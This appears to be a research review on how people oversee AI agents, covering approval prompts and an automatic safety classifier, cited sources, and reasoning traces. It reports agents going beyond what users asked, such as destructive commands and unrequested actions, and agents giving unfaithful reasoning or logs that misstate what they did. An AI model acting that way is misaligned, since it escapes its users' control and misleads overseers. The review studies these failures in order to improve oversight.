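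The company's earlier tests help with that last problem because they used real work. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' normal work, so false alarms seem to be rare. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, though that sample was small and the version was older. Willison points out that even in the August study, 11% of the dangerous commands would have got past auto mode.

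The testers also had less to lose than most users because they weren't working in their own codebases. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was in a controlled environment. A tester who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment might have refused it at work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and real users may go many sessions without seeing a dangerous command. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use, but it would need a very large correction to approach 89%.

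Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm was also more common in manually approved sessions at every other severity level the company tested.

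This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, although the two modes were equally safe. And because so many users had set broad rules, some harmful commands in "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt.

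### Tests by other researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but two smaller studies asked people to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each volunteer to one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
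|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information cut the share of unsafe requests they approved by more than half, but each decision took about twice as long. With only 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

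Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the review time in the earlier calculation would fall from six hours per catch to a little over three.

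A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had passed on, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9%, so seeing fewer prompts did not make people more likely to refuse. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked an even smaller share. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time.

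Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people who had to review every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many people would welcome it. The group blocked about two-thirds of the other actions.

People caught far more in these two studies than in Anthropic's. This is consistent with the research on rare targets. Unsafe or unrequested actions made up 50% of the prompts in one study and 39% in the other, and nobody answered more than 18 prompts. The people and the actions also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Even in these easier conditions, people who saw an ordinary prompt let through 40% to 55% of the actions they should have stopped.

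### The case for human approval when the stakes are high

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier tests suggest that users may be better placed to judge some actions because they know what they meant by a request. In most of the misses the company examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and auto mode might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The August study did not test this advantage of users, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for.

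Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people need to oversee agents while they run, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance and some mistakes are serious or irreversible. They also argue that prolonged use of AI wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires. They propose designing agents to support the overseer, for example by pausing at important moments and helping the person regain a sense of what the agent is doing. Theirs is a position paper and does not test whether such designs would help people catch more mistakes.

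Some products already reserve approval for important actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the rules for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

There is also a legal argument for approval in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that for actions such as making payments, emailing outsiders and changing live databases, reviewing them afterwards is not enough if the outcome is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. But it also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.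 An employee who approves 200 commands a day could be blamed for authorizing one that deletes a database, even though they had little chance of noticing it.

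## Do cited sources help users know what to trust?

Users often have little to base a decision on when they answer an approval prompt. A cited source gives them something to check. Research agents attach links to the claims in their reports. Chatbots and search engines do too, and most of the evidence on whether citations help users know what to trust comes from those tools.

Citations should help users accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, provided that users check the sources. When users trust an answer just because it has a link, they accept more right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an agent tells an employee that the last shuttle leaves at 6:40 and links to the operator's timetable. The employee can catch a mistake by opening the timetable and looking for 6:40, but may instead assume that the agent looked up the time and leave the link closed.

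### Sources and explanations with right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each one, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system, Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three sources, or with both. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but could not search the web.

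| What came with the AI's answer | Users right when the AI was right | Users right when the AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 89.0% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 95.4% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 105.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 103.0% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people got both, they did best on the questions the AI answered correctly, but on the questions it got wrong, the explanation cancelled nearly all the benefit of the sources.

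Even with sources only, about two-thirds of users accepted a wrong answer. The last column adds the two rates, as for Ana and Ben. The best total is barely above the 100% expected from accepting answers at random. The totals are low partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. People who know a subject would probably do better.

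The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, users would get more questions right with sources and an explanation than with sources only once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources only, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. Users might rely more on an AI they knew to be accurate, but Kim and colleagues' participants never learned which answers were right.

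### What happened when people opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. Participants opened a source in 26% of these tasks. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the sources closed and 19.5% when the AI gave none. Opening a source was also associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (81.7% compared with 74.8%).

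These figures suggest that sources helped mainly when people opened them to check the answer. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They spent about a minute longer on the task, and nearly two-thirds of them still gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. If opening the sources caused the whole improvement and the AI were wrong 10% of the time, users would spend about 80 minutes on sources for each extra wrong answer they rejected. They would also reject fewer right answers.

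Sources also seemed to raise confidence just by being there. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most people never clicked on them. Some participants treated missing sources as a warning, and 29 said they had gone against the AI's answer for that reason.

A contradiction in the explanation helped users about as much as sources did. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Users were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent, so about 70% still accepted the wrong answer despite a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect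 and highlight contradictions. However, they did not assign contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier.

### Irrelevant and invented citations

Kim and colleagues used good sources, so their experiment cannot show the effect of bad ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested irrelevant citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They asked 303 participants to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and for some of them the researchers replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions.

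Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but ratings varied so widely that a difference of 0.13 could be due to chance.

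Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, where checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than participants trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Seeing the address may therefore be enough to remove the extra trust that citations create when the source is obviously irrelevant, but it would not reveal that a relevant page fails to support the claim. People who checked also tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. Finding a random citation did not noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

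A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that references raise trust even when they are invalid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated search results on nine public issues. References increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, by as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links prompted some checking. The effect of references varied by topic and was significant for inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six.

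People also seem to reward irrelevant citations when they choose between answers. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two AI systems. In a sample of 800 conversations, citations that did not support the claim raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as those that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature were more discerning than the general public. *SciArena* (2025), which used a similar platform for scientific questions, found that they preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. Expertise probably explains some of the difference, but the researchers also had access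 to the sources and were there to judge the answers.

### How often people open the links

In ordinary web searches, people open cited sources far less often than Kim and colleagues' participants did. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its search results, even though 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, according to Pew Research Center. The true click rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers tracked only the first three links.

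Chatbot users seem to check sources more often, though still in a minority of cases. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system tested. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. In *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) describes a UK survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This figure counts people rather than answers, so the share of answers they check could be much lower.

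In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. Being watched may make people more careful, so laboratory rates may overstate how much they check in private.

Checking isn't worth the time when a wrong answer would have almost no consequences, so none of these rates by itself shows that people check too little. Not opening the links is harder to defend when an error could cause harm and the cited page often does not support the claim.

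### How often the source supports the claim

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They used an automated classifier to compare each cited statement with its sources, then corrected the result for the classifier's errors. They estimated that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements (confidence interval 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and Google's summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

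Research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on research questions and used another model to judge the citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

With GPT-5.4, about 94% of citations led to a relevant page, but only 48% supported the claim they were cited for. A user who opened every link and checked only that the page was on topic would therefore have noticed at most about one in eight of the unsupported claims.

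Citations also became less reliable as agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

A long list of sources may therefore look like thorough research while being less likely to support what the agent wrote. Newer models have since replaced both of these. The method may also make them look worse than they were. When several sentences came before a single link, the researchers treated the link as the source for all of them, although the agent may have meant it to support only the last.

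Other tests found much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The estimates differ partly because the tests used different questions, models and standards for "support". Users cannot assume that any of these figures applies to their own work, but they could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the citations in one report.

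### What a citation cannot show

An answer could mislead by leaving something out, even if every citation supported its claim. Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade Google's summaries against criteria written by physicians. Of the points the summaries lost for accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Suppose a summary correctly describes a drug's benefits, with a source for each, but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. A reader could open every link and never find the warning. This may be one reason accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements. Summaries without citations also scored about as well as those with them.

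Citations do not show everything the system found. ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into its own searches, retrieves a set of candidate pages and cites some of them, according to *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026). *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that the pages a system visits can differ from those it cites. If an agent recommends a supplier and cites three good reviews, the user cannot tell whether it left out ten bad ones or failed to find better evidence.

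A citation may not show where an answer came from, because a system can write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for their results. Both experiments with individual answers also added their citations afterwards. Ding and colleagues searched Google for pages that matched the chatbot's answer, and Kim and colleagues added sources from Perplexity to text from ChatGPT. A source added this way can still help a user check the claim.

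Finally, *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can be false, or misleading without its context.

### Evidence for an agent's actions

Many of an agent's claims are about what it did, and no published page can support them. If an agent reports that it booked a seat on the 6:40 shuttle, the timetable shows only that the shuttle is scheduled. The user needs other kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps.

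| What the agent reports | Evidence the user could check | What the evidence may not show |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets the requirements | Results of a test run | Requirements that no test covers |
| The form is complete | Screenshot of the form | Whether the website accepted it |
| The shuttle is booked | Confirmation from the operator | A second booking made by mistake |
| Only temporary files are gone | Log of commands and deleted files | Whether someone needed one of those files |

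This evidence is most useful when it comes from something other than the agent. The agent's report that all tests passed is only another claim, whereas the testing program's output records what happened. A booking confirmation that the operator sends straight to the employee is also independent evidence.

Such evidence can also make work look reliable when it isn't. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed every test that participants could run. Passing tests may reassure users in the same way as links do, even if the tests cover only half of what the users asked for.

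Users can check evidence faster when they don't have to search for the relevant part. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a design that opens a panel with an excerpt from the cited page when the user clicks a citation. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, can identify the exact characters in a document that a claim is based on. Suppose a report has 40 citations. Spending a minute on each source would take 40 minutes, while reading 40 quoted sentences at ten seconds each would take less than seven. The software should copy the quotation directly from the source, because a model could misquote it. The user may still need to open the page when the context matters.

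Where the evidence appears also affects whether people look at it. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources and found that people hovered over them far more often than they clicked. Collapsed lists and footers seemed to discourage checking. Showing a quotation from the source when people hover over the citation would fit what they already do.

For actions, the equivalent is to show the result next to the request. An employee who sees "Requested: Tuesday, 6:40" above "Confirmed: Wednesday, 6:40" can spot the mistake in a second or two, but might miss it in a page of logs. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took longer to answer prompts that included the original instruction and a log. Matching the two automatically could save some of that time. For code, the agent could list each requirement beside the test that covers it and leave a blank where there is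 no test, so the user can see which requirements are untested.

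## Does seeing the agent's reasoning and steps help users catch errors?

Many agents show how they arrived at a result. They may give a short explanation, display the reasoning text the model wrote before answering, or keep a trace (a record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons). This gives the user more to check, but it can also make a wrong result look carefully worked out.

### Explanations that persuade

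In Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Earlier research on simpler AI systems had found the same problem, although explanations seemed to help at first. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that in the studies reporting a benefit, the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they never looked at its reasons.

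Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

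Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the phrases behind its answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

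The logic questions suggest a reason. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. Someone who couldn't solve the question would therefore see a plausible argument whichever answer the AI recommended.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people judged those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such clear mistakes.

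### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it saves the user enough work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

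The highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong exits in large mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Solving a large maze takes a long search, and following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker. The path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help. The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, so their theory does not reliably predict how hard a task must be before an explanation helps.

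The format of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, probably because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In another version, the path turned blue once it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

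Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this argument in *In Search of Verifiability*, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this because checking a path is much faster than finding one. Highlighting the words that most influenced an AI's judgement of a review shows something about how the AI works, but the user still has to read the review to know whether the judgement is right.

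To support this, Fok and Weld compared 29 tests from earlier papers. In all five tests where explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the results, so an independent classification might fit their theory less well.

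Mazes are also a favourable case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. An agent's explanation can be consistent and still lead to a wrong answer. It can also be harder to verify that something doesn't exist than that it does. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. If an agent finds a shuttle at 6:40, the user can check the timetable entry. If it reports that no shuttle runs after 6:40, the user can see from its steps where it looked, but not whether it missed a later shuttle elsewhere.

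### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but users often don't see all of it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products tend to hide these steps, so most people have no established way of inspecting them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning text helps people who can't easily check the answer themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right on half of them, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The last column adds the two rates, and accepting answers at random would average 100%.

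| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 106.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 46.0% | 121.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 115.0% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 116.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% | 120.8% |

The figures in Palod and colleagues' study don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell whether it is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw none, but no more wrong ones. They did as well overall as people who saw arguments for both sides. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

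The differences in how people handled wrong answers could also be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 such judgements. Showing people arguments for and against an answer may well be the best way to help them reject wrong ones, but a larger study is needed to confirm this. Even the group shown both accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Participants seemed to treat reasoning they found helpful as a sign that the answer was right. They judged 86.7% of answers to be correct when they said the full reasoning helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they said the reasoning didn't help (66.7% against 55.8%), perhaps because confusing reasoning more often accompanied a wrong answer.

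### Which flaws readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with a picture and the reasoning behind it. In most cases the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning, and they asked everyone whether it contained a factual or logical error.

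| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

People were much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or inventions. Unlike a contradiction, a missing premise isn't visible on the page, so readers can notice it only by working out what should be there. They may also fill the gap themselves without realizing it. Some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case ignoring the gap was reasonable.

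People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it less (1.99). Confident wording made people less critical. Across sound and flawed reasoning together, they reported an error 40.5% of the time when the text used words such as "definitely", and 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "perhaps".

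The layout of the reasoning can make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for those who moved through highlighted steps one at a time, 82.5% for those who saw the steps as simple code, and 85.6% for those who saw a graph linking each number to the calculation that produced it.

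These scores are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. A better measure is how often students found the step that contained the error, which rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the graph. Students could check each step without looking anything up because the problem contained every number they needed. But an agent's trace often depends on web pages, and a graph of its actions does not show whether the agent read those pages correctly.

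The experiments by Park and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show which errors and layouts make reasoning easier to check. Neither had a group that judged answers without seeing any reasoning, so they don't show whether people would do better or worse without it.

### Does the reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Suppose an agent picks a hotel because it came first in the search results, then writes that it chose the hotel for its location. That explanation isn't faithful, even if the location is good.

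A model's reasoning text does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence of this from Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). They also cite work that found only a loose link between correct reasoning and correct answers.

Users may not be able to tell which explanations are faithful. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanations had the highest share of positive ratings, 83.0%, although a different model had written them afterwards. The text that the answering model itself produced had the lowest share, 56.5%.

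Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, is largely irrelevant to checking a single answer. If an agent's working includes a sum, the user can check the sum regardless of how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when users try to predict how the agent will behave next time. Someone who reads that the agent chose a price because it came from the official website may stop checking where prices come from. That trust is misplaced if the agent would have used any website.

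An agent's trace describes its actions as well as its reasons, and the descriptions of actions can also be wrong. In one test of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype from the shuttle example, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the order on the website contained only two.

### Small errors in a long trace

That test comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed research on how people check an agent's trace. The paper reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. All of them worked at one large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, and eight took part in both the first and second studies.

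In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had the same controls as in the shuttle example and a series of screenshots to look through. One task was to work out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family that visited four times in a year. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old.

Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In most of these, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed. None of those three found the right answer.

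A little algebra shows why a small error matters. Suppose the two-year-old gets in free, an adult ticket costs *a*, the five-year-old's ticket costs *y*, and the passes cost *p* in total. The family then saves:

4(2*a* + *y*) − *p*

If the agent's estimate of the child's price is $5 too high, its answer is $20 too high, and the same error in the adult price makes the answer $40 too high. The agent can do all the arithmetic correctly and still lead the family to buy passes that don't save them money.

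The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants noticed that ticket prices also varied by day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. The agent had to pick one price to give an answer, and none would have suited everyone.

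Participants did better on a simpler task, putting a pizza in an online basket, where only one of nine completed attempts went wrong. In a third task, finding all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, five of ten attempts were wrong, usually because the agent didn't scroll down to the relevant section.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was too long or repetitive. Some checked it only if the final answer looked odd, so they would miss a plausible but wrong figure for the savings on aquarium tickets. Others had doubts but didn't act on them, including one who noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

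### Three ways to summarize a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes show the agent's main actions, and arrows show their order.
- **Citations.** A short text explains the answer and how the agent found it, with links to screenshots.
- **Requirements and assumptions.** A checklist shows what a correct answer has to satisfy, followed by the choices the agent made that affect the result.

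For the aquarium task, a flowchart might show that the agent opened a ticket page, found the prices and calculated the saving. A list of assumptions could include that the family does not live in Washington and that the child's ticket price is an estimate.

The researchers made the summaries by hand from real runs of the agent. Participants judged whether the answer to each finished task was correct, and they could still open the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

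| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best, but the list itself may not be the reason. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. The difference between the list and the flowchart was also only six judgements.

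People spent longer with the list, and they opened the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some did this because they found it hard to connect the list to what the agent had done. The extra reading may have helped them find errors, in which case people might catch fewer with a clearer list.

The scoring also differed between summaries. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the citation tasks, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. This may have made the citations look slightly better than they were.

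### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can carry out a sensible step badly. For example, the step "Find the ticket prices" looks the same in a flowchart whether the agent read the right price, read the wrong one or estimated it.

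Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only about 83%. An unreasonable process is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 50%. Users should therefore treat an unreasonable process as a warning, without being much reassured by a reasonable one.

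Stated assumptions help because users often know things that the agent doesn't. A family from Seattle can immediately see that the assumption "not a Washington resident" is wrong. If the agent hadn't listed its assumptions, they would have to realize that residency affects the price and then notice that the agent never asked about it. Park and colleagues' participants usually missed this kind of omission.

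The agent's assumption about residency seemed to depend on the website. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that it consistently treated the same family as Washington residents on the Seattle Children's Museum site, which listed all its prices on one page, but as non-residents on the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box. A user who saw only a sensible series of steps would have no reason to suspect that the assumption varied.

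Lists can also show what the agent failed to find. One participant preferred the list for this reason, and felt that the other two summaries made the result seem more certain than it was.

### A new interface and more confident mistakes

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot.

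Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied which interface came first and which tasks went with each, making the comparison fairer than in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. The answers came from runs with GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

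The paper gives accuracy as percentages and confidence as averages. Together, these imply the counts in the first two rows.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
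| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface did not help people spot more wrong answers. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual results vary. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are usually considered small, medium and large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. When people correctly spotted an error, they did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but there were so few of these judgements that the confidence interval includes zero, so the interface may not save any time.

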